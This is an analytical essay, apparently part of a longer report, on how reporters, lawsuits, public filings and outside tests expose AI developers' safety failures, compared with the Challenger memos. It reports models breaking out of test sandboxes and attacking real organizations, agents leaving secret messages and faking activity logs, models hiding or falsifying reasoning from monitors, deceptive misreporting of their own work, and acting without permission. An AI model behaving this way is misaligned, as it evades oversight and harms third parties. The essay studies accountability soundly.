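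OpenAI told Vox that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign its exit papers. Vox reported that its sources thought this was a new policy and that, when its reporter asked about that, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." A little more than a day after the article appeared, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the exit papers had included a provision for canceling equity. He said the company had never used it and that he "did not know this was happening".

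Piper checked that statement against more documents in a second article on 22 May. Business Insider reported that in April 2023 Altman had signed incorporation papers for the holding company that handled the equity, and that several passages in them gave OpenAI almost unlimited discretion over that equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter telling departing employees that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their units. According to the extract reproduced by mhlakhani (2024), Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the secrecy agreement.

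Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took the signatures to suggest that Altman had known after all. The signatures prove only that he had the chance to know, since a chief executive may sign incorporation papers without reading every clause. The evidence against Kwon is stronger, because the condition appears in one plain sentence of his letter.

Kwon told staff that the company had noticed the problem about a month earlier, and Altman said it was already changing the wording. But OpenAI had not told the former employees who were still keeping quiet under the old agreements, so the public learned of the policy from Piper. OpenAI then told her it was contacting those people to release them from the ban on criticism and assure them their equity was safe. This made it easier for other reporters to find sources.

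In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters obtained Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable behavior by the company's chatbots. One rule allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Other rules permitted remarks demeaning protected groups, and false statements if they carried a disclaimer, as *Meta's internal AI rules let chatbots use romantic language with minors* (2025) recounts. The document recorded that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it.

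Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but said the examples were mistakes and contradicted its policies. Questions from Horwitz earlier that month had led the company to remove the passages about flirting and romantic roleplay with children before Reuters published the story. Nothing suggests that Meta had planned to disclose the rules.

His story resembles Boffey's article of February 1986 on the booster seals in several ways.

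| | Boffey on NASA, 1986 | Horwitz on Meta, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Six internal papers, two of them warnings about the seals | One rulebook of more than 200 pages |
| What they established | Staff had warned of a danger | Staff had approved a harmful practice |
| Authentication | NASA declined to comment, then never disputed the papers | Meta confirmed the rulebook |
| Official response within a day | Rogers questioned NASA's officials in private | A senator demanded Meta's records |
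| First correction | NASA redesigned the joint after the accident | Meta deleted the passages before publication |

The officials reacted equally fast but had very different powers. Senator Josh Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, told the company to preserve its records and produce documents "so Congress can investigate". Rogers acted under a presidential order, but a senator's letter cannot compel a private company to hand over anything, and Congress would have needed a subpoena.

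Senator Edward Markey, who as a congressman in 1986 had proposed barring Thiokol from NASA contracts, also wrote to Meta. He cited the story and repeated an earlier request that the company keep minors away from its chatbots. Markey found it inexplicable that the passage had been in the rules. Meta's explanation that it was a mistake is hard to accept in full because so many departments approved the rules, although some of the people who approved the 200-page document may not have read it closely.

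Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called documents like this some of the best available on how chatbots can be expected to behave. A rulebook is more informative than one employee's warning memo in that it records what the organization decided. But Horwitz could not have learned from Meta's rulebook how often its chatbots had actually flirted with children. That would have required records of their conversations.

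### Warnings about monitoring and security

The New York Times, which had published the NASA memos, also published the closest parallel to them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organizations. On 29 September, the newspaper's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) disclosed that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack, writing that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the article's text in Business Standard (2026), executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The two employees said the company took no extra precautions.

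The reporters had seen the messages, so there is little doubt that the warning came before the attack. Independent evidence also supports what the employees wrote. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face hack only a week after it happened, and then increased its monitoring of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI itself listed "expanded monitoring" among the improvements it made while it paused some of its training for two weeks.

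OpenAI had already begun to repair the weakness described in the emails by the time the Times published them. The article revealed that OpenAI's executives had heard about the problem in time to act. The company's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that it took all safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them, but recognized that it needed to move faster. *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), an account of the article by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, does not report that he disputed the emails.

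NASA released Cook's and Davids's memos within days, and the Rogers Commission questioned the people who had written and received them. The Times summarized the OpenAI emails, so its readers cannot tell whether the two employees foresaw an attack on another company or were complaining more generally. They also cannot tell whether better monitoring would have stopped the attack or only revealed it sooner.

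The same article had firmer evidence on OpenAI's ordinary computer security, because outside researchers spoke by name and OpenAI acknowledged the flaws they found by paying them. Mohan Pedhapati of the security firm Hacktron said his team had found a flaw that could have let him read employees' messages on Slack, the company's internal chat service. OpenAI at first questioned the team's methods. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, disparaged the researchers in a shared channel, then apologized, and the company paid them $6,500. Patrick Wardle of the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation said his team's report of a flaw exposing users' chats had produced no result until he contacted Stuckey and a friend at the company. OpenAI fixed that flaw and paid $500.

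Reuters traced similar complaints to before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had warned top executives and the board about weak internal security, according to the Reuters article in AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could study projects unrelated to their job. It kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub, a service for storing code. Three of the sources also said changes to internal testing tools did not always get a regular security review, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI: Reuters reveals internal security alerts* (2026).

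OpenAI disputed how much this had exposed, saying that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled repositories and that the shared one did not contain the model weights. It also said that it now reviewed its tools periodically. These specific answers weaken the suggestion that a spy could have stolen the company's most valuable secrets, but they do not address the complaint that managers ignored years of warnings. On that point, the spokeswoman Elana Widmann replied that OpenAI was one of the world's most heavily targeted organizations and that its recent actions showed its security program "identifying risks and responding decisively".

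Some of those actions came before the article. One source told Reuters that an executive had moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August. On 2 November, the day before Reuters published, OpenAI announced that outside researchers would join a new round of security work (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings*, 2026). The timing could have been a coincidence or a response to Reuters, since companies often learn of a critical story when the reporter asks them for comment.

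Reuters began its article with an OpenAI engineer whom federal agents had arrested in October on a charge of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. Several former employees said they were not surprised. The charge does little to support their complaints, because stricter control of code would not have kept a recorder out of a meeting room. Prosecutors also said in a court filing that the engineer had used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. This is more relevant, because the five sources had criticized that sort of broad access. Even so, nobody has shown that the practices the sources described made the alleged spying possible.

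### News that the companies were already releasing

Some stories that look like exposés are closer to company announcements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), published as an "exclusive" on 7 August, reported that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in a coming model. OpenAI itself had given Axios the news. On 18 August, OpenAI also announced that it was pausing some work on models for safety reasons, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

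The most prominent case is harder to classify. On 28 September Maxwell Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had dropped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company's researchers had raised concerns during internal tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want it to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the results to Zeff on the record. The model was worse than its predecessor in two respects:

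- It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or had not done.
- It pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes reaching for outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

The Journal broke the story, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The Journal's report included an interview with Jain, so the company must have agreed to explain itself before publication. Altman was due to speak at OpenAI's developer conference the next day. Zeff therefore probably beat an announcement by hours or days. But OpenAI might have let an unreleased model disappear quietly if no reporter had asked.

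The decision was made internally. Managers canceled the launch after researchers objected, which is what Thiokol's engineers had wanted in 1986. OpenAI was under unusual pressure at the time. The week before, it had disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission, and it had paused the training of its most advanced models. Publicity about those incidents may have made managers more willing to listen, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

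A company's admission that its product failed a test is believable because it goes against the company's interest. But the company chooses which failures to describe. The title of Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes Jain's verdict, but an outsider who does not know the standard cannot tell how far short the model fell or whether earlier models would have met it.

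Two days before Zeff's report, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had done something an independent evaluator would consider a problem. Neither company had published this number. The cases included models escaping from test environments, trying to avoid monitoring and hijacking websites. Mills did not name her sources or say how many she had.

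OpenAI had by then disclosed several individual incidents, and Anthropic had given rates of misbehavior in a system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities, risks and test results. Mills added the scale. But the total is hard to interpret because it includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, most of the cases are not known to have harmed anyone, and some came from tests in which staff were trying to make the model misbehave.

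Mills also said that the companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. If models misbehaved in 20,000 of 500,000 runs, the rate would be 4 percent. The same number of incidents in 10 million runs would be a rate of 0.2 percent, which is far less troubling. Similarly, the O-ring damage became informative only when investigators looked at all the flights, including those without damage. Anthropic's system card gives such context for its Claude Opus 5.5 model, which tried to escape a test environment in 1.5 percent of runs, but only in experiments where it could not complete the task any other way.

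The number is still meaningful. Investigating tens of thousands of cases is a large job, and the companies clearly did not yet know how serious many of them were. Altman publicly acknowledged that OpenAI's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

### What opinions prove without records

Mills had many more sources for her next major report, published in November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, and cited no internal documents. Her sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to control, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Several employees thought executives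 had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson partly agreed with the critics. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," the spokesperson said, adding that the company might slow down or hold models back even at a cost, and had already delayed the early training of one model to improve security. Neither company acknowledged making any immediate changes because of the article.

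Accounts from two dozen people are good evidence that the worry is widespread among those who know these models, or at least among those willing to talk. Some thought that researchers could solve the problem and others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether, which makes it less likely that Mills heard from only one faction. Senior people had also voiced similar fears under their own names. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment wrote on X that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

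But even many senior sources can't establish what happened in a test. A model that is "difficult, if not impossible" to contain might escape once in ten attempts or once in ten thousand. A test report would give the number of runs, the instructions, the safeguards in place and what the researchers did next. An outside expert could use a log to check whether the model had concealed its reasoning or had just reached an answer in fewer written steps. Without a report or a log, even an expert has to trust the source's interpretation and the reporter's summary of it.

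The sources' motives are mixed evidence of whether their concerns are credible. Employees who own shares may lose money if a release is delayed, which makes their concerns more believable. But the claim that a model is too powerful to sell also makes its developer look impressive to investors.

OpenAI's critics had faced the same difficulty two years earlier. In June 2024, nine current and former employees accused the company of recklessness and secrecy in The New York Times' *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher and one of the nine, had made only one specific complaint. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the group's contracts might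 have prevented them from saying more. Despite the thin evidence, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan cited the Times article in a letter to Altman.

An anonymous account is much more useful when it includes something the company can confirm or deny. Three people told The Washington Post in 2024 that OpenAI had pressed its safety team to rush through new tests so that GPT-4o could launch in May. They said the company had invited staff to a party for the model before the testing began, according to the text in the Sun Journal. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that it "didn't cut corners". But The Verge noted that another, unnamed representative had told the Post that the company squeezed the safety review into a single week and that this was "just not the best way to do it". The Post could not show that the shorter review had missed anything, but it did establish how long the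 review took, which people outside the company can argue about.

Outsiders can sometimes assess a disputed question without technical records. In March 2026 OpenAI indefinitely halted its plan for a sexually explicit chatbot. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* cites Financial Times sources who said that employees and investors had worried about risks to minors and unhealthy emotional dependence. Parents and psychologists could assess those concerns themselves. But OpenAI had already delayed the release during an internal debate, so the coverage was at most one influence on the decision.

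Ignoring an insider's opinion until it comes with proof would also be a mistake, one that Marshall's managers made the night before Challenger's launch. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy, saw a similar demand in a blog post the company published in 2025, and objected to the idea that "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting on a concern. His objection is persuasive as advice to managers, who can order another test or wait a month, but a reporter can do neither. If two dozen insiders were worried, a regulator or a congressional committee would have good reason to demand the test results, though the insiders' opinions would not be a substitute for them.

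### How closed the companies are

People often describe AI developers as closed, and in one sense these cases contradict that.

| Report | Main evidence | Who was first? |
|---|---|---|
| Vox, May 2024 | Exit papers; unnamed former employees | The reporter, although OpenAI had begun changing the wording |
| Horwitz, August 2025 | Meta's rulebook | The reporter |
| Mills, September 2026 | Unnamed sources, number not given | The reporter for the total; the companies for some incidents |
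| Zeff, September 2026 | OpenAI's head of safety systems, by name | The reporter, probably by hours or days |
| The New York Times, September 2026 | Emails; two unnamed employees; named outside researchers | The reporters, after OpenAI had added monitoring |
| Reuters, in AsiaOne, November 2026 | Five unnamed people | The reporters, after OpenAI had begun repairs |
| Mills, November 2026 | More than two dozen unnamed people | The reporter for the extent of the worry; some executives had voiced it |

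The two Times articles, the Post's report on GPT-4o, the Reuters investigation and Mills's November article relied on accounts from more than 40 insiders in all. Before the Challenger accident, by contrast, no engineer who knew about the joint seems to have spoken to a reporter. Reporters covering AI can evidently find sources inside the companies before a disaster.

The figure overstates the number of people, because the same person may have talked to several newspapers. Some of Mills's sources also worked outside the companies. The openness is uneven across developers, with OpenAI the main subject of most of these stories, Anthropic sharing two of them, and none mainly about Google. This doesn't show that OpenAI is the least safe developer, because a company with many unhappy former employees will produce more stories than an equally careless company whose staff are content. Kokotajlo told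 the Times that OpenAI's security seemed terrible but added that its competitors were not much better.

Reporters have a much harder time getting records than opinions. The documents they obtained were contracts, a rulebook and messages, and none were test results or logs of a model's actions. The contracts and rulebook were probably easier to leak because many people had copies, which would have made the leaker hard to identify. OpenAI gave its exit papers to departing employees, and Meta wrote its rules for staff and contractors. Fewer people are likely to hold the full results of a dangerous-capability test, and fewer still could take them without leaving a trace.

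Private papers can also become public too late to help. In April 2026 The New Yorker drew on notes that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, had kept while he worked at OpenAI. According to Tech Brew, his main safety demand during OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft was a promise to stop competing with any rival that came closer to building highly capable AI safely, and to start helping that rival. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft could veto a merger with such a rival. The public learned of this about seven years later.

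### Context, security and selective leaks

One good reply companies can make to stories of this kind is that a leaked paper or a single number lacks context. Mills's total and OpenAI's explanation of what its shared code repository did not contain both show that this objection can be correct. But the company is usually the only one that can supply the missing context. NASA answered Boffey's article by releasing its own records on the seals, which let reporters judge the memos for themselves. An AI developer that objects to a partial account without publishing the rest is asking readers to trust it on the point in dispute.

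Security is a harder objection to answer. A published description of an unrepaired flaw could help a thief or a hostile government steal valuable model weights. This justifies withholding technical details until the company has fixed the flaw, but not hiding that executives dismissed a warning. OpenAI withheld such details when it acknowledged Wardle's discovery in its release notes without explaining how it worked. The Times reported the two employees' emails without printing anything an attacker could use.

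The controls that stop spies also stop leakers. Reuters's five sources complained that too many people at OpenAI could read too much, and the company has since restricted access to sensitive work. If these measures work, fewer employees will see evidence of a safety failure outside their own team, and a company searching for a foreign agent will more easily notice someone copying files for a newspaper. Staff who asked for tighter security had good reasons, but they may have made future document leaks less likely.

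The remaining objection is that leakers choose what to leak. Employees who are satisfied with a company's precautions have little reason to call a reporter, and someone who has lost an internal argument may pass on only the papers that support their side. Companies also select what reporters see when they offer one outlet an exclusive or an interview with an executive about a decision that reflects well on them. Hindsight makes the problem worse for stories about ignored warnings. A large developer must receive many warnings, most of them about things that never go wrong. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, reporters look for the warning that came true. Someone would have to read all the other warnings, and the replies, to know whether executives were careless or unlucky. The Rogers Commission could ask NASA for such records, but a newspaper depends on people willing to share them.

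## Public records, court files and outside tests of AI systems

A reporter with no source inside an AI developer can read what the company publishes, request papers it has given to governments, follow its lawsuits and test its products. This shows them a fair amount about models already on sale, but much less about what happens inside the company before a release. In 2026, several developers' models broke into other organizations' computers during tests, and two of the companies acknowledged it publicly only after a news outlet found out.

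### Why FOIA opened NASA's files

Stuart Diamond of the Times got the reports he wanted through FOIA in 1986 because government auditors had written them. He could read about Thiokol's rent only because an auditor had looked into it. Thiokol's own files were closed to him, under a principle the Supreme Court had confirmed in Forsham v. Harris (1980). The Court held that the raw data behind a medical study were not agency records, even though a federal agency had paid for the study and had the right to obtain the data. FOIA likewise does not cover an AI developer's test logs as long as they stay with the company.

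Once a company sends a document to a federal agency, anyone can request it under FOIA, but one of the law's nine exemptions protects confidential business information. In most such cases, courts used to ask whether releasing the information would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in 2019, when it ruled against the Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper seeking individual stores' food stamp revenue. It held that business information is confidential at least where its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. An AI developer could usually meet both conditions.

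These limits matter because the federal government now tests AI models itself. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the Commerce Department had agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their most powerful models before release, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The announcement later disappeared from the department's website. A reporter could use FOIA to request the agreements and the department's own reports. But the department could withhold anything the companies supplied in confidence, and other exemptions protect national security secrets and officials' internal deliberations. A reporter using FOIA is therefore more likely to learn that officials received a warning than to obtain the test results behind it.

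### What developers publish and what they file

System cards are the fullest regular account of a model's faults, but they cover only the tests the developer thought to run. Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that its pre-release tests had not shown how badly its models could behave in that year's break-ins. Earlier system cards had described milder versions of the same behavior. The company had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real.

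California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to file written reports of safety failures with the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The text of the law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts these reports from public records requests.

| What SB 53 requires | Who receives it | What the public can see |
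|---|---|---|
| The developer's safety framework and reports on its models | Anyone | The published version |
| Summaries of the risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months | The emergency office | Nothing |
| A report of a critical safety incident, within 15 days of discovering it | The emergency office | Nothing |
| A warning of imminent death or serious injury, within 24 hours | The police or another suitable authority | Nothing, unless that authority releases it |
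| A yearly summary of incidents, from 2027 | The governor and legislature | Anonymous, combined information |

The office may pass individual reports to legislators and the governor, but CalMatters (2025) noted that even these officials may get redacted copies. The reports can also contain little detail. The law requires a form that covers the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model.

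Few incidents qualify under the law. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, which a California State Assembly analysis described as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, an official from the emergency office told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The law also covers some dangerously deceptive behavior by models, but only outside an evaluation. OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, but this happened during a test.

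A state official defended the threshold by saying the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable, since an office that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook a serious one. There is also a reason for secrecy, since a company may describe a weakness more frankly if attackers cannot read the description. But together, the threshold and the secrecy prevent outsiders from distinguishing a company that has had no serious incidents from one that has failed to report them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

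California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny, and its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. OpenAI opposed an earlier, stricter bill but has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, but it does not require the office to publish the reports. Public lists of incidents cannot replace them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a list that includes the entry *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026). But the OECD compiles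 its list from news coverage, so it will not include an accident that no reporter has heard about.

### The break-ins of 2026

Developers measure a model's hacking ability with "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into mock computer systems and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, a private testing firm, built such exercises for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. In each company's case, test machines were connected to the internet by mistake, and the models attacked real targets. Because the four companies had similar accidents with the same supplier, it is fairly easy to compare how they handled the news.

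Anthropic voluntarily disclosed break-ins by its models in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. The company said that OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face nine days earlier had led it to search its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet and found six in which a model had broken into an organization's systems, affecting three organizations in all. In the worst case, a model got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. Another model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, a public library of code, and 15 computers ran it within about an hour.

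Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything, so a reporter could not have relied on victims to complain. Hugging Face, however, caught the intruder and published an account on 16 July, before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose models were responsible.

OpenAI also disclosed its accident at Irregular, a testing firm, without waiting for a news report. One of OpenAI's models had attacked a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. OpenAI wrote that Irregular told it about the accident on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had alerted Irregular to Anthropic's own case. OpenAI had published an account by 5 August.

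The Information broke the Meta story in an exclusive, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, and Meta confirmed it on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", Gold reported in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Huo (2026) called Meta's statement brief and vague in NPR's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. Meta promised a "full retrospective" once it had the facts, according to Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (2026).

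Google kept quiet the longest. Its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, once by guessing passwords and twice with login details it found in public code. Irregular told Google in late July, but the public did not learn of the intrusions until 18 September, when The Wall Street Journal reported them, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests, and Google kept it quiet* (2026).

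| Developer | Real targets entered in Irregular's tests | Who told the public first? | Details withheld at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organizations, and a further case disclosed in September | The company | The victims' names |
| OpenAI | A website | The company | Not established |
| Meta | One company | A news outlet | The victim's name; most of the circumstances |
| Google | Three companies | A newspaper | The victims' names; which Gemini model was involved |

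Google argued that the hacks did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). The company said that Gemini had done no damage and had stopped each time it detected that a target was real. Google had also made sure the affected companies knew, and changed its testing. That probably met its obligations to the three companies, but it did not inform other developers' customers or legislators, who were already debating how common such accidents were.

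The claim that Gemini stopped is also less reassuring than it sounds. In July, Anthropic had similarly said that its most recent model broke off an attack after recognizing that the target was real. When Anthropic's researchers later restarted the model from various points in the same episode, it usually continued the attack, and they concluded that the good outcome might have been luck. Gemini stopped in all three of its tests, which is stronger evidence than a single case. But a model that stops only half the time would still stop three times in a row with a probability of one in eight, and nobody outside Google could rerun the tests.

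### What outsiders could check

In July Anthropic had described the break-ins involving its models as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By 9 September it had changed its mind. Its researchers had edited the evidence shown to Mythos 5 to make it clearer that its surroundings were real. The model mostly went ahead anyway, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic wrote that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what the model said it believed. The company also released the record of that episode for others to examine.

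A reporter reading the July post could not have discovered the error. The experiments needed the full transcripts and the model itself, and Anthropic had both. Anthropic's first search had also missed a January 2026 break-in, which staff found while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluation group. METR's plan to investigate gave Anthropic a reason to look again before METR had found anything.

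Outsiders learned more where models left traces on other people's computers. Simon Willison kept a running log of these discoveries in *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"* (Willison, 2026). By mid-September, four independent researchers had found that OpenAI's agents had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis, websites that anyone can edit. Three of the four then reported that in May OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of code. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own records and found test edits, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool and hundreds of thousands of data queries.

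None of this required a leak, because the evidence was on servers that OpenAI did not control. The company could neither withhold it nor choose which parts to show. Reporters could also have worked from the companies' own statements. By early August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all named Irregular, so the obvious next step was to ask each of the firm's other customers whether the same thing had happened to them. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* had pointed out that silence from Google and Meta did not mean they had nothing to report, and both did have something to report.

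Public traces are limited too, because they can show what a model did but not who at the company knew about it. In October, Anthropic published an account of its agents' activity on certain websites but did not name the sites. According to Willison, The New York Times relied on two unnamed sources to report that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form.

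Independent evaluators can see more than reporters, but generally on terms the developer has accepted. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, would assess how its models had behaved in the Hugging Face attack. Mission Local reported that their review covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The reviewers also agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and repaired its failures. Developers have separately let some evaluators examine their internal safety systems. Anthropic's later agreement with METR was broader. It allowed employees to share confidential information and had an eight-week term with an option to extend.

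The UK's AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, was more forthcoming about its own mistakes. On 28 July it discovered that models it was testing, which it had deliberately given internet access, had taken unauthorized action against real people and organizations. It reported the incidents on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute counted 19 such instances in 122 attempts at two exercises, and described how one model had invented a second person to vouch for its malicious code.

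### What lawsuits have brought out

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. The public sees only what the parties file and the judge does not seal, but this can include documents that a company would not choose to publish.

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The record of Musk v. OpenAI includes years of emails among the founders and the testimony of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that two years earlier he had written a 52-page memo for the company's independent directors, accusing Sam Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He also acknowledged that much of his evidence came from one colleague, Mira Murati. A reporter with only a leaked copy of the memo might not have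 learned this, which is a good reason to prefer testimony to a document alone.

OpenAI answered that Musk had himself supported a for-profit structure, had wanted to control it and was now trying to slow down a rival. The dispute was about how the company was organized, so neither side had much reason to ask for safety test results.

Families' lawsuits give a closer view of how the product behaves. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. In their complaint, they quoted his conversations with ChatGPT at length and said that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without ever cutting off a conversation. OpenAI denied causing his death, replying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards, in breach of its terms of use. Both accounts of the conversations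 could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still give dangerous answers in between. Anyone judging between them would need the whole record, since each side chose its own excerpts.

The Raines also alleged that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety testing into a week, an account that unnamed sources had given The Washington Post the year before. Unlike the newspaper, the family's lawyers could demand the test schedule.

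State attorneys general can obtain internal documents in the same way. In January 2026, a filing in New Mexico's child-safety suit against Meta disclosed messages in which the company's safety staff objected to chatbots that played minors in romantic scenes with adults. The state alleged that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had resisted stricter limits. Meta replied that the state had selected the messages to mislead, and that they showed Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. The filing showed who had argued against such chatbots, which Jeff Horwitz could not have learned from Meta's rulebook.

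### Testing the products

Reporters can also test chatbots themselves. Four months before he published Meta's rules, Horwitz, then at The Wall Street Journal, reported on hundreds of test conversations with the company's chatbots. Some of the chatbots had engaged in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the testing "manufactured" and said it did not reflect how people normally used the products, but it tightened the restrictions on minors' accounts. Meta had a point, because deliberately provoking failures does not show how often ordinary users encounter them. But a few failures are enough to show that a supposedly absolute rule does not hold.

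Testing is much less effective at finding rare faults. If a chatbot misbehaves in one conversation out of 100, a reporter who tries 300 conversations will miss the problem only about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). But Anthropic's first search found six break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, 300 attempts would have had about a 1 percent chance of producing one. The reporter would also have needed the right model, running without its usual safeguards in a badly configured test, and some of the models in the 2026 cases were not on sale.

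### Who can demand the rest

After a story appears, several bodies can require an AI developer to produce documents, though each has a narrower purpose than the Rogers Commission had.

| Body | What it can demand | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| A congressional committee | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | Individual members can only ask |
| The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency | Documents and written answers, even without accusing a company of anything | Much of what it collects stays confidential |
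| A state attorney general | Documents for an investigation or lawsuit | There must be a possible violation of law |
| A court | Documents relevant to the case before it | Somebody has to sue, and the judge can seal the papers |
| The European Commission | Documents from developers of general-purpose models | The request must concern the AI Act, and business secrets are protected |

In September 2025, a few weeks after Horwitz's story about Meta's rules, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Google's parent, to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children. After the Hugging Face attack, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI, according to Mission Local. Members of Congress also asked the company for important records, "to little avail".

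Congress reacted to the press quickly, as it had in 1986. In a letter about the Meta break-in, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) cited Reuters's report of 5 August and called for federal testing standards and "disclosure obligations". But the senator was asking for rules that did not yet exist, whereas Rogers was already acting under a presidential order.

A president has no general power to open a private company's files. Thiokol was private too, but its executives came when Rogers summoned them, partly because their largest customer was cooperating with him. AI developers also sell to the government, but they have many other customers, so losing one contract would threaten them less.

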